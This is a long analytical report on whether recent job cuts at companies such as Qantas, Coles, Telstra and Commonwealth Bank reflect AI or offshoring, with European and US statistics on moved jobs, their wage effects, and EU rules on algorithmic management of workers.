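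Accenture's incentive to automate the work depends on how Qantas pays it. If Qantas pays for each person on the contract, Accenture loses revenue whenever software replaces one of them. If Qantas pays a fixed price per invoice, Accenture keeps the saving and has a strong reason to automate. The public doesn't know which applies. A good test would be to compare the number of people Accenture has on Qantas's work in 2027 and in 2030. If the number falls sharply while Qantas processes as many invoices as before, the move will have been a step towards automation. If the number stays level, the move will have been ordinary offshoring.

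### Coles and Telstra

The supermarket chain Coles is the most useful comparison with Qantas, because it made nearly the same deal three months earlier and gave cost as the reason. In August 2026 it extended its contract with Accenture to marketing, finance, human resources and technology, and moved several hundred jobs, mostly to India. The supplier, the destination and most of the functions were the same as at Qantas. "Maintaining our cost leadership is critical," the company said, according to Novaknown. Coles also expected some technological benefit from the partnership, as Maguire (2026) reported for the news service MLex, but it evidently thought the savings were reason enough.

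Jose and Chen say that other large Australian companies have also cut staff at home and expanded in India, the Philippines and Vietnam without mentioning AI. The bank NAB seems to be one of them. According to MacroBusiness' *“The Spirit of Australia” plans to outsource jobs to India* (2026), NAB's union said the bank was shrinking its Australian business division while adding 237 jobs in India and Vietnam. These examples show that companies in the same country and the same year moved similar work for other stated reasons, but they don't prove that AI was irrelevant at Qantas.

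The telecommunications company Telstra is harder to judge. In 2025 it set up a seven-year, A$700 million joint venture with Accenture, which owns 60%, to speed up its use of data and AI. The venture was supposed to build AI agents and tools to support Telstra's employees. In February 2026 the venture proposed about 209 redundancies of its own, partly by "moving some work to the joint venture team in India", according to Novaknown. MacroBusiness puts the cuts reported that month at 650 jobs, which may include the 209, and quotes a Telstra spokesperson confirming that some would go to a "specialist hub" in India.

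Unlike Qantas, Telstra had spent about a year on an AI programme before these cuts, so AI may well have replaced some of the work. But offshoring better explains the work that went to the Indian team, because people there do the same tasks. Successful AI would also be an odd explanation for those moves, since the people affected worked for the venture that was meant to introduce it. Nobody can divide the total between the two causes unless Telstra says how many of the jobs went to India and how many disappeared.

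### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia was already using an AI system when it announced job cuts, but the system did not replace the workers. In July 2025 the bank said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer phone calls. It said the bot had cut calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank reversed the decision, accepted that the jobs weren't redundant and apologised.

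The bank's own figure of 2,000 avoided calls a week gave reason to doubt that the bot could replace 45 people. At five minutes each, 2,000 calls take 167 hours, the work of four to five people on a 38-hour week. Even if the calls lasted ten minutes and agents were idle a quarter of the time, the bot would have replaced only about a dozen people. The avoided calls would have had to last about 50 minutes each to fill the working week of 45 people. The bank may have had other savings in mind, but a program can work as advertised and still do far less work than the job cuts imply.

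The union has also accused the bank of cutting jobs in Australia while hiring for similar ones in India. This claim needs different evidence from the voice bot claim. Job adverts with matching titles offer some support, but a bank can need software engineers in both countries at once. Better evidence would show that a team in Bengaluru took over the tasks of a specific team in Sydney.

### IBM France and the Associated Press

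IBM announced in January 2026 that it would cut its European workforce by 10%, including 328 jobs in France, mostly in consulting and support services. The company said it had hired too many people during the pandemic, according to Eurofound's *IBM France, Internal restructuring in France* (2026). Union representatives argued that AI was a motive and that IBM was hiding it because the public takes a poor view of AI's effect on jobs. One of the unions, the CFDT, also objected to the transfer of activities to cheaper centres abroad and to a lack of transparency about the economic reasons.

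Neither overhiring nor AI explains the transfers well. A company doesn't need people abroad to take over its consultants' work if it has too many consultants or if AI already does the work. But IBM could have cut some jobs because it had overhired, moved others abroad and automated a few. The Eurofound entry has no figures on the transfers and doesn't name an AI system, so the case mainly shows that critics suspect AI even when a company gives another reason.

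The Associated Press, an American news agency, plans to cut eight photo editing jobs in the United States and hire new people in India to do the work. *AP News Labor Group Blasts Agency's Photo Layoffs in Move to India* (Katz, 2026) describes this as the latest step in concentrating photo and video production there, an explanation that doesn't involve AI. The union says the plan violates its labour contract and has asked for an arbitrator's ruling.

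This is a clear case of offshoring, because the agency is cutting eight jobs in one country and recruiting for the same work in another. Photo editing requires considerable judgement about which picture best conveys the story and whether it is authentic. The agency evidently thinks it can hire people with that judgement abroad, without first breaking the job into routine tasks as a freight forwarder might.

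### What companies gain by naming AI

Gal argues that companies have an incentive to exaggerate the role of AI, because job cuts made to save money may draw criticism, while the same cuts can look innovative as part of an "AI transformation". Qantas shares rose 6.3% on the day of the announcement. Cheaper oil contributed to the rise, and investors may have welcomed the lower costs more than the technology.

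Companies don't always have an incentive to cite AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 53% of Americans worried that AI would put someone in their household out of work, so a company that wants to reassure its staff or the public may prefer to blame overhiring. Coles, which competes on price, could tell shareholders that it was keeping costs down. Companies probably choose the explanation that their most important audience will like best, so the stated reason is weak evidence for or against AI's role.

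### Rehiring after AI-linked cuts

Some employers that cut jobs because of AI later found they still needed people. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, began recruiting human customer service staff again in 2025, and its chief executive admitted it had gone too far in using a chatbot to cut costs. Ford said in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted 350 experienced engineers after its AI quality control tools performed worse than expected. Because that number includes promotions, it isn't a count of rehired workers.

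The KSL article, which describes both cases, says it is unclear how common such reversals are. It also reports that hiring managers in fields such as finance, law and marketing told the recruitment company Robert Half that their companies had cut jobs mainly because of AI or automation and then hired for the same or similar roles. The most common reasons for hiring again were that the technology needed more human oversight than expected and couldn't reproduce what experienced employees knew about the organisation. Robert Half makes money when companies hire, but the reasons are believable, and they resemble the problem of the forwarding desk losing its experts.

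None of these accounts establishes that the new jobs were abroad. The claim that they will be comes from the research company Forrester. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports Forrester's survey finding that 55% of employers regret laying off workers for AI. It also reports Forrester's forecast that companies will quietly reverse half of all layoffs attributed to AI, with the jobs returning offshore or at significantly lower pay. The article's headline presents the forecast as already happening. The survey result doesn't confirm the forecast, because an employer can regret a layoff without reopening the job. Even if the forecast came true, it wouldn't show how many jobs had moved, because it groups offshore jobs with lower-paid ones.

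Still, the mechanism is plausible. Suppose a company dismisses 20 support agents in Leeds because it expects a chatbot to do their work, then finds a year later that it needs 12 people. It has already paid the severance and has no experienced team left in Leeds, so it would have to recruit and train new staff wherever it hired. Much of the extra cost of moving the jobs is gone, so it may well hire the 12 people in Manila.

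This would look like ordinary offshoring, since the AI doesn't do the tasks and the wage gap explains the choice of Manila. But without the failed chatbot, the company might never have dismissed the team in Leeds. Anyone using the four questions would miss this unless they also asked why the original jobs ended. Commonwealth Bank reversed its decision within weeks, early enough for the affected employees to keep their jobs. Companies that take a year to notice the same mistake have less reason to hire in the same place again.

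## How many jobs move, and what happens to workers at both ends

Most of the companies in these disputes never said how many of the lost jobs went abroad. Counts across many companies better show how common such moves are, but they differ in what they include.

### What the European Restructuring Monitor counts

Eurofound's European Restructuring Monitor has recorded large job cuts and expansions since 2002. Correspondents in the EU countries and Norway screen the business press every day for new cases. According to Eurofound's *Methodology*, a case qualifies if it affects at least 100 jobs, or at least 10% of the workforce at a site with more than 250 employees. Moving 40 accounting jobs abroad would qualify if the jobs came from a site with 300 employees, but not from one with 200 or 500.

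Eurofound classes a case as offshoring when the activity leaves the country, whether it stays inside the company or goes to a supplier. It uses "outsourcing" only for suppliers in the same country, so a deal that sends most of the work to a contractor in India counts as offshoring.

Eurofound assigns each case a single type, the one that accounts for most of the lost jobs, or "internal restructuring" if no type dominates. To avoid double counting, it leaves cases that span several countries out of its totals, and adds national entries only where the cuts in one country are large enough and the press reports them. The steelmaker ArcelorMittal's 2025 plan to move up to 1,400 support jobs from seven European countries to India, for example, appears under "World". These rules probably hide a good deal of office centralisation, because a company that gathers its administration into one shared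 service centre often cuts a few dozen jobs in each of many countries.

Eurofound calls the coverage indicative rather than representative. Large firms, and therefore manufacturers, are overrepresented, and the figures come from companies' first announcements.

### Fewer announced moves abroad

Offshoring accounted for 7% of the job losses in the monitor from 2003 to 2007, 4% during the recession of 2008 to 2010, and under 3% in 2015 and 2016. Manufacturing was by far the most exposed sector. *European company restructuring practices in the twin transition* (Litardi and Hingre, 2025) found less offshoring from 2014 to 2024 than in the previous decade. Ireland had 10 cases, compared with 47 from 2003 to 2013. Most offshoring was still within Europe, but the destinations were changing. Recent Irish cases include moves to Lithuania, China, India and Mexico.

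But few companies have brought work back. The Dutch bank ING used the same database and found that moves out of eurozone countries have outnumbered returns in every period except 2016 to 2018. Nearly half the offshoring announcements came from companies in Germany, Belgium and France.

Eurofound's *Company restructuring and the twin transitions* (2025) concludes that digital change rarely drives a company to move. But it relies on company announcements, and a company can leave software out of its stated reasons even when software made the move possible.

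In Litardi and Hingre's interim figures, announcements from 2021 to 2024 that referred to digital change included about 92,700 planned job cuts and 257,400 planned new jobs. The totals do not show whether the people who lost jobs could do the new ones.

### Eurostat's survey of firms

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks firms directly how many jobs they moved, so its survey is a better guide to the total than press reports. The survey, *International sourcing, business functions and global value chains*, covers firms with at least 50 staff in 22 EU countries and Norway. Between 2021 and 2023, these firms lost 152,023 jobs by moving work abroad and created 52,853, a net loss of 99,170. The gross loss over the three years was 0.22% of their total employment.

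Only 3.2% of the firms moved any work abroad, the same share as in 2014 to 2017, although fewer countries took part then. Of the firms that moved work, 73% sent some of it to another EU country and 19% sent some to India. Dell'Anna and Becquet (2026) may have misread the 73% figure when they wrote in *Outsourcing*, a Euronews article, that the "vast majority" of EU businesses had moved jobs abroad.

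Office work now moves more often than factory work. Of the firms that moved work, 47% moved management or administration, 29% moved IT services and 27% moved production. Production still lost the most jobs (53,577), followed by management and administration (33,818). IT lost the largest share of its jobs, about 0.5% by Dell'Anna and Becquet's estimate. About a third of the net loss was in highly skilled jobs, so firms were not moving only routine work. Germany had a net loss of about 50,000 jobs, half the total.

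Nearly two-thirds of the firms that moved work had fewer than 250 employees. Eurofound's monitor would include such a firm only if it cut at least 100 jobs at once, so the decline in recorded offshoring may partly reflect moves too small to qualify.

The survey is weak evidence for judging AI's role because it ends in 2023, about a year after ChatGPT appeared, and counts only the direct effect of a move. If a firm survived because it moved its accounts department, the net figure leaves out the jobs the move saved.

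### European announcements that mention AI

Hurley, Sostero and colleagues (2026), in *IT sector in focus*, searched the monitor for terms such as "AI", "machine learning" and "big data". They found 164 cases among more than 32,000, or about 0.5%. That share understates the recent frequency, because the database goes back to 2002 and the published series on AI starts only in 2017. If nearly all 164 cases date from 2017 or later, and all the cases in the database are spread evenly over time, the share since 2017 is a little over 1%.

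Until 2024, most restructuring cases that mentioned AI created jobs. Since 2025, AI has also appeared in announcements of job cuts. Eurofound's *Announced net employment effects of restructuring mentioning AI* (2026) charts all the jobs lost or gained in each case, even if AI was only one of several factors. If a company cut 500 jobs because sales had fallen and 20 because of a chatbot, the chart would include all 520. It would omit a company that replaced 500 people with software but called this "simplification" and didn't mention AI.

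Hurley and colleagues say the announcements don't show whether AI caused the redundancies or was a pretext, for example to hide financial problems or mismanagement.

### The American count of AI layoffs

US employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). The report is a monthly count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps dismissed employees find new work. Employers attributed 20,992 of the cuts, or 28%, to AI, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), which the Chinese financial site CFi.CN based on the same count. From January to November, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, which is 21% of all announced cuts and two-thirds of the AI cuts Challenger has recorded since 2023.

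AI's share of cuts has risen quickly, partly because other cuts have become rarer. AI cuts were up 160% from the same months of 2025, while total cuts were down 41%. AI's share a year earlier was therefore only about 5%. If total cuts had stayed at their 2025 level, the same number of AI cuts would have made up about 12% of them.

The monthly figures also swing too much to measure how fast AI is replacing people. November's AI total was more than 16 times October's, and a few large employers can cause a jump like that by announcing plans that will take years. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) states that employers "shed" the 75,321 jobs in November, but the figure counts announced cuts, and many of those people are probably still at work. Andy Challenger, the company's chief revenue officer, said consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing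 AI and linking it to long-term plans.

Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast advise employers to name in their plans the work that AI changes. Naming the work would make an employer's claim about AI easier to check, but it wouldn't show whether the employer had also hired someone in Manila to do the same tasks.

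### One hundred jobs in four counts

These figures don't separate moved jobs from automated ones. For example, suppose the retailer from the first section had employed all 100 of its payroll clerks in Lyon. It moves 60 of the jobs to Poland, automates the other 40, and attributes all 100 cuts to AI.

| Count | Jobs recorded | Recorded as |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restructuring Monitor, by type | 100 | Offshoring |
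| Restructuring Monitor, AI series | 100 | Cuts in an announcement that mentions AI |
| Eurostat survey | 60 | Moved abroad |
| Challenger, if the clerks were American | 100 | Attributed to AI |

Eurostat's figure is the only correct measure of how many jobs moved, but it leaves out the automated jobs. Adding the monitor's offshoring total to its AI total doesn't solve this, because it would count each clerk twice. To separate offshoring from automation, each firm would have to report how many people it had hired elsewhere for the same tasks and how many hours of work the software had taken over.

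Current proposals for better statistics focus on automation. *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs* (Goodger and Wierzbicka, 2026) describes a Brussels workshop where participants chose four priority indicators: vacancies for junior staff, AI exposure and use by occupation, changes in firms' structure due to AI, and labour's share of national income. None of these directly tracks whether a job has moved to another country, though a measure of firms' structure could be designed to include such moves.

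### What workers lose when their jobs move

The most detailed evidence on offshoring and pay comes from *The Wage Effects of Offshoring* (Hummels, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2014), which used records linking Danish workers to their employers, and those employers to the goods they imported. A growing firm may both import more and pay more, so simply comparing imports with pay would be misleading. The researchers therefore used changes in foreign supply and transport costs, which affected firms differently depending on what they already bought and from where. They then tracked how each worker's pay in the same job changed as the firm's offshoring changed.

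More offshoring raised the wages of highly skilled workers and lowered those of low-skilled workers. Doubling a firm's offshoring changed these wages by a few per cent at most. Among workers of similar skill, those who did routine tasks fared worse.

People who lost their jobs fared much worse than those who stayed. Workers who left offshoring firms in large layoffs lost more earnings than other displaced workers. One plausible reason is that if a firm's competitors are offshoring too, a clerk it lays off may need a different occupation, while a clerk from a firm in financial trouble can look for the same job at a healthier competitor. Among the workers from offshoring firms, the low-skilled had larger and longer-lasting losses.

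Studies of layoffs in general suggest how large such losses can be. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) followed Pennsylvania employees with at least six years in the job. In the long term, those who left sharply shrinking firms earned an average of 25% less per year than similar employees who kept their jobs. Pennsylvania's heavy industry was in decline at the time, in the 1980s, so losses may be smaller elsewhere.

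In *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries*, Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2023) applied the same method to seven European countries. Losses were smallest in Denmark and Sweden and about three times as high in Italy, Spain and Portugal, mainly because displaced workers there were less likely to find another job. Offshoring might therefore hurt a payroll clerk in Turin considerably more than the Danish results suggest.

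In the first section's cost example, a job costs the firm 48,000 a year at home, and moving it abroad saves 24,000 a year. If the whole 48,000 were pay, a worker whose pay fell by 25% would lose 12,000 a year, half of what the firm saves. Severance of 20,000 would cover that loss for 20 months. These studies are also evidence against Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg's assumption that displaced people find other work at the going wage.

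All three studies predate current AI, and the Danish one measured offshoring by imports of goods, so it provides little evidence about office work. AI could make the losses worse if it reduces demand for clerks while their jobs are moving abroad. It could also help some clerks learn a new occupation faster.

Two European studies compare offshoring with technological change. Holtgrewe, Leitner and colleagues (2024) found that neither had much effect on whether workers felt their skills matched their jobs. Offshoring left some workers overskilled, but only temporarily, which is weak evidence against lasting deskilling among people who keep their jobs. Technological change left some underskilled. *Employment effects of offshoring technological change and migration* (2023) found that robots in manufacturing reduced employment in every occupational group, most of all among craft workers. Robots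 replace physical work, so this finding is a poor guide to how language models will affect jobs in an accounts department.

### What the receiving countries gained

Some of the best evidence that outsourcing jobs can improve people's lives comes from India. The economist Robert Jensen arranged for recruiters to visit randomly chosen villages over three years and help young women apply for jobs in call centres and similar offices (*Do Labor Market Opportunities Affect Young Women's Work and Family Decisions?*, 2012). Women aged 15 to 21 in these villages were 5 to 6 percentage points less likely to marry or have a child in that period than women of the same age in villages without recruiters. More of them took jobs or continued their education.

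The jobs also gave families a reason to keep children in school. Oster and Steinberg (2013), in *Do IT Service Centers Promote School Enrollment?*, found that when an IT service centre opened in India, enrolment at nearby schools rose by 5.7%. The effect was very local and came entirely from schools that taught in English, the language the employers wanted.

The value of such a job to a recruit depends on what else they could do. If a recruit in the cost example earns 10 an hour but would otherwise have earned 6, the recruit gains 6,400 a year. That is about half what the displaced worker loses, but it raises the recruit's income by two-thirds.

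The trade body Nasscom estimated that India's technology and outsourcing companies employed about 5.8 million people in the year to March 2025. Its Philippine counterpart, IBPAP, put employment in the industry there at 1.82 million in 2024, and the Polish association ABSL counted more than 450,000 people in business service centres that year. The Indian total includes software engineers and people who serve Indian customers, so it is far larger than the number of jobs that moved from abroad. All three figures are too old to show the effect of the AI agents that companies use now.

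### Signs that AI is removing offshored work

CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reports that automation has started to replace tasks that outsourcing workers in the two countries used to do. The fall in contracts for freelancers in developing countries and the slower hiring at 13 Indian outsourcing firms support this. The hiring study that covered India was too imprecise to show a shift in either direction.

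The change may be slow to appear in total employment, because many of these companies can shrink without dismissing anyone. At the 60% turnover that the industry estimates for contact centres, a site with 1,000 agents must hire about 600 a year to stay the same size. If software takes over 30% of the work, the site needs only 700 agents, so it can hire 300 that year, half as many as before, and still keep everyone who wants to stay. The loss falls mainly on people looking for a first job, like the women Jensen's recruiters helped. A fall in entry-level vacancies would therefore be an earlier warning than a fall in headcount.

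According to Autor and Thompson's argument about expertise, agents' pay could rise if AI takes over the simple questions and fall if it takes over the difficult ones.

### Central Europe as a stopover

Franzetti analysed the monitor's restructuring data for the Joint Research Centre and found that Eastern European countries, Portugal and Ireland recorded most of the announced job gains and had more announced gains than losses, while France and Germany had the most announced losses. The gains include jobs from new factories and local growth as well as jobs moved from elsewhere.

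Hurley and colleagues traced 59 announcements by IBM in Europe between 2005 and 2025. At first the company cut jobs in countries such as Germany and Sweden and expanded in Czechia, Hungary and Poland. In 2016 it shifted functions from Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands to India, and in 2023 it cut jobs in Slovakia and moved work from Hungary to Mexico. A country that attracted jobs through low wages can evidently lose jobs to a cheaper one, though the announcements don't show that the same tasks moved each time.

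Eurostat's survey also shows jobs leaving the region. Slovakia had the highest share of firms moving work abroad, at 11.4%, even though its labour is cheap by EU standards and Eurostat associates high shares with small economies where labour is expensive. Only 1.1% of Polish firms moved work abroad, probably because Poland more often receives it. Dell'Anna and Becquet calculated that moving work abroad still eliminated about ten times as many jobs as it created in both Poland and Hungary.

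## Rules on how software manages workers

The EU's most detailed rules on algorithmic management protect platform workers, because delivery and ride-hailing companies were the first to use such software widely. A warehouse picker or call-centre agent with an ordinary employment contract has to rely on data protection law, a partly postponed law on AI and, in some countries, a works council.

### The Platform Work Directive

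About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024, covers both their employment status and the software that manages them. If a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive also sets the EU's first requirements for algorithmic transparency, according to the European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe*.

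For a courier in Lisbon, the rules on software would work roughly as follows. The platform has to tell the courier which automated systems it uses, what data they collect and what mainly determines their decisions. It may not process data about the courier's emotional state or private conversations, or collect data while the courier isn't working. Only a person may decide to suspend or close the courier's account, and the platform must give written reasons. If the courier contests the decision, the platform has two weeks to answer. If a decision infringed the courier's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

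These rights apply to self-employed couriers too, so a platform can't avoid them by hiring freelancers. But they don't limit how fast a courier has to work, set a price for a delivery, or require pay for waiting time. Employee status might get couriers paid for waiting, because minimum wage law would then apply to at least part of that time.

The directive applies to platform work done in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters. It covers a courier in Lisbon who works for a Californian company, but not a logo designer in Dhaka who works for a client in Munich. Platforms that operate across borders must also declare work in the country where people do it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). This helps a labour inspectorate find out who works in its country and for whom. The requirement doesn't restrict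 where a platform can put its dispatchers or complaints desk.

### Four countries on time

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four met the deadline, Stawiska (2026) reported for EUobserver in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, an article for the Hungarian news site 444, lists them as Italy, Slovakia, Estonia and Lithuania. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted all of these except Lithuania.

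About half of the other countries were debating bills at the start of December. France was still drafting its law. Poland also missed the deadline and now risks fines, according to Interia's *Minął unijny termin. Polsce grożą dotkliwe kary* (2026). In Germany, the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, had only recently asked the government to present a bill, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) wrote in *Employees without Employers*.

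The delay matters because a directive mainly binds governments. A courier in Warsaw generally can't sue a private platform under it until Poland has passed a law, although Polish courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can. The new laws may also be weak, since unions told Stawiska that some countries planned to use them to weaken existing protections.

The directive also requires countries to give people who work through an intermediary, such as a subcontractor, the same protection as those who deal with the platform directly, but a courier may struggle to enforce this against a small subcontractor that can suddenly close. The Bundesrat suggested requiring food-delivery platforms to employ their couriers themselves, and Bronowicka and Kocher support a ban on subcontracting in the industry. Such a ban would address the union's concern about subcontractors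 at Lieferando, but it would also raise costs, and Glovo's proposed redundancies in Spain suggest that some couriers could lose their jobs.

### Automated decisions under data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers ordinary employees as well as platform workers. Unlike the directive, it needs no national law to take effect. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as a dismissal. One exception is a decision that is necessary for a contract, though the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

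If a manager approves every dismissal that a program suggests, an employer can argue that the program didn't make the decision alone. Courts have limited this argument. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of Uber drivers whose accounts had been closed for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the company hadn't shown the review was more than symbolic. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily.

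These rulings would matter for an EU warehouse run like the British one, where two weeks below target triggered an email that a manager had to forward. If the manager could do nothing except forward it, a dismissal that followed might well count as automated. Article 22 would probably not apply if the manager looked into the reasons and sometimes cancelled the warning.

Even when a decision isn't fully automated, the GDPR limits which data an employer may collect and gives workers access to their own data. But Pape (2026) notes in *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that the GDPR leaves room for interpretation about when an employer may monitor staff. Consent is seldom a good justification for monitoring, because an employee who depends on the employer's salary can't freely refuse.

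The GDPR was also written to protect privacy, and many complaints about algorithmic management are not about privacy. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can comply with data protection rules while setting unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. LanguageLine's interpreters, for example, could have received a complete and accurate copy of their data and still have had seven unpaid hours in the middle of the day.

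### The AI Act and its postponed duties

The EU's AI Act classes many workplace AI systems as high-risk, including those that filter job applications, help decide on promotion or dismissal, or monitor and evaluate performance. Systems that allocate tasks are also high-risk if they do so based on workers' behaviour or personal traits. A program that gives each order to the nearest courier would therefore probably not be high-risk, while one that saves the best orders for couriers who rarely refuse would be. The Act doesn't list call-volume forecasting as high-risk, even though the forecasts determine how many people get shifts.

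Most of the duties fall on the company that develops the system, which must manage its risks, check the quality of its data and document how it works. An employer that only uses the system has fewer duties. Pape mentions two of them, informing workers before using the system and ensuring human oversight. The act also requires employers to follow the developer's instructions and keep the system's logs for at least six months. The act doesn't give workers a vote on whether to introduce the system.

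These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU agreed in 2026 to simplify its digital rules, moved the date for employment systems to 2 December 2027. Since February 2025, employers have already been banned from using AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre in the EU therefore can't use software to check whether its agents sound bored.

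The Omnibus also removed machinery from the high-risk rules that apply directly. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), written by two officials of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), gives the example of a warehouse forklift whose AI is supposed to brake when somebody steps in front of it. If the system fails to recognise the person, the driver may have no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to the separate rules on machinery. Ståhl and Romani accept that manufacturers can follow technical standards in the meantime, but argue that a standard can't create a protection that the law doesn't guarantee.

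A larger gap is that the AI Act doesn't cover rule-based software, such as a simple scheduling program. The table applies the three laws to four invented decisions.

| Decision | Platform Work Directive | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, high-risk duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A food-delivery app closes a courier's account | A person must decide, give reasons and review the decision on request | Applies if no person had a real influence | Apply from December 2027 if the system is AI |
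| A rule-based program cuts an agent's shifts and a supervisor approves it | Doesn't apply | Applies only if the approval is a formality and the effect is serious | Don't apply |
| AI scores warehouse pickers and a manager dismisses the lowest | Doesn't apply | Applies if the manager relies heavily on the score | Apply from December 2027 |
| Managers move a call centre from Lyon to Manila | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Don't apply |

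The agent in the second row is in a common situation and has the least protection of the three individual workers.

### What the European Parliament asked for

In a resolution of 17 December 2025, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law that would close this gap. The law would cover every worker and employer in the EU and use the Platform Work Directive's definition of automated systems, so it would apply whether or not a program counted as AI.

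Employers would have to tell workers in writing which systems they use, for what purpose and with which data, by the first working day. Job applicants would get this information when they apply. Before introducing or updating a system that directly affects pay, evaluation, task allocation or working time, the employer would have to consult workers' representatives. A human would always have to be involved in decisions to hire, dismiss or discipline someone or change their pay. Workers could demand an explanation of decisions about shifts and tasks, and ask for a review if they thought the decision had infringed their rights.

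The Parliament also wants to ban employers from processing emotional or neurological data about workers, trying to predict who will join a union, or tracking people outside working hours. The tracking ban would apply to the French supervisors who used vehicle trackers to comment on what drivers had done at the weekend, though the GDPR arguably forbids that already.

Under these rules, the agent in the table could find out why the program had cut the shifts, and the reason might be a low forecast. The agent wouldn't necessarily get the shifts back, because the resolution doesn't set a minimum notice period or guarantee a number of hours.

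The resolution can't force the Commission to act. It also contains several concessions to business. It calls for an impact assessment first, including a test of the effects on competitiveness and small firms, and for the burden on employers to depend on their size and the risk.

### The Quality Jobs Act

The European Commission plans to address algorithmic management in a Quality Jobs Act, which would also cover health and safety, subcontracting, the effects of the digital and green transitions, and enforcement. It first consulted unions and employers in December 2025 and January 2026, and 34 organisations replied. A second round ran from 20 July to 28 September 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026), the part on algorithmic management is meant to make automated decisions more transparent and protect employees from excessive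 monitoring.

The Commission hadn't adopted the proposal by the end of November. Aloisi and De Stefano reported on 30 November that Roxana Mînzatu, the executive vice-president in charge, hoped it would do so in early December. They expected the proposal to include a chapter on algorithmic management. *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, notes that the Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several laws. After the Commission adopts a proposal, the Parliament and the national governments still have to negotiate it. The Platform Work Directive took nearly three years from proposal to adoption, and countries then had two years to apply it. At that pace, even a proposal in December might not help the agent in the table before the 2030s.

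The unions' main worry is that the Commission will choose guidance over law. ETUC (2026) called for binding legislation in its reply to the first consultation. When the second began, industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, published a statement in which ETUC said that the Commission had picked the right issues, but that the non-legislative options it often listed wouldn't bring the necessary change. ETUC says its members report automated dismissals, invasive surveillance and more intense work. These reports show that the problems exist but not how common they are.

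The labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano want employers to assess a system's risks before and during its use, and to suspend it if it does harm. They would also keep employers responsible for software that comes from an outside supplier, as LanguageLine's scheduling program did. *Regulating AI at Work* (2026), a University of Oxford policy brief, finds that existing rules leave many of the harms unaddressed and sets out eight options for new rules.

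### The employers' case against a new law

BusinessEurope (2026), which represents employers' federations, replied to the Commission that no new law on algorithmic management is needed. It lists ten EU laws that already apply to AI at work, from the GDPR to the rules on working time and equal treatment. It argues that another law would delay the use of AI in Europe, widen the productivity gap with other regions and undo the simplification just achieved by the Omnibus. It calls the Platform Work Directive over-prescriptive and designed for a very specific type of company. Instead of a new law, it wants a single guide to the existing requirements, public and private investment in skills, and lower compliance costs for small firms. It also says it is ready to explore talks with the unions.

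Part of this is persuasive. A company that introduces a scheduling program may have to carry out one assessment for data protection and another for health and safety, and later follow the AI Act. The *Position paper on AI and algorithmic management at work* (2026) by BDA, the German employers' association, makes the practical suggestion that the laws should refer to each other so that a firm has to do each thing only once. There is also a case for waiting, because the AI Act's employment duties haven't started and most countries haven't applied the directive, so nobody can yet say how well either works.

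But waiting won't extend the AI Act to software that isn't AI, or the directive to people who don't work for platforms. BusinessEurope itself notes that algorithmic management is built into companies' processes well beyond AI. It gives this as a reason not to disrupt those processes, but this is also why the AI Act misses so much of the software that manages workers.

BusinessEurope also cites a Eurobarometer survey in which 62% of Europeans view robots and AI at work positively. The Parliament's resolution gives the same figure, and adds that over 80% of Europeans support rules to protect workers' privacy and 77% support involving workers in designing the technology.

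The claim about competitiveness is harder to assess, but the cost example in the first section allows a rough estimate. Moving a job abroad saved the firm 24,000 a year. If a new law cost 500 a year per worker, which is a guess, it would add about 2% to that saving. Such rules would therefore change few decisions about location, mainly for jobs that were already almost worth moving. They could discourage some firms from buying the software, which seems to be BusinessEurope's larger concern.

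### The German works council's right to agree

German law gives workers more influence over monitoring software than any of the EU rules do. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement before it introduces technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long interpreted "designed to monitor" as "capable of monitoring". A phone system that records how long each agent talks therefore requires agreement, even if the employer bought it to connect calls and promises never to look at the records.

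If the two sides can't agree, either can take the matter to a conciliation board, whose decision is binding. The board has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The works council can ask a court to stop an employer who goes ahead without it. In practice, the right leads to written agreements, for example that managers will see figures for a team but not for individuals, or that they won't use the data to discipline anyone.

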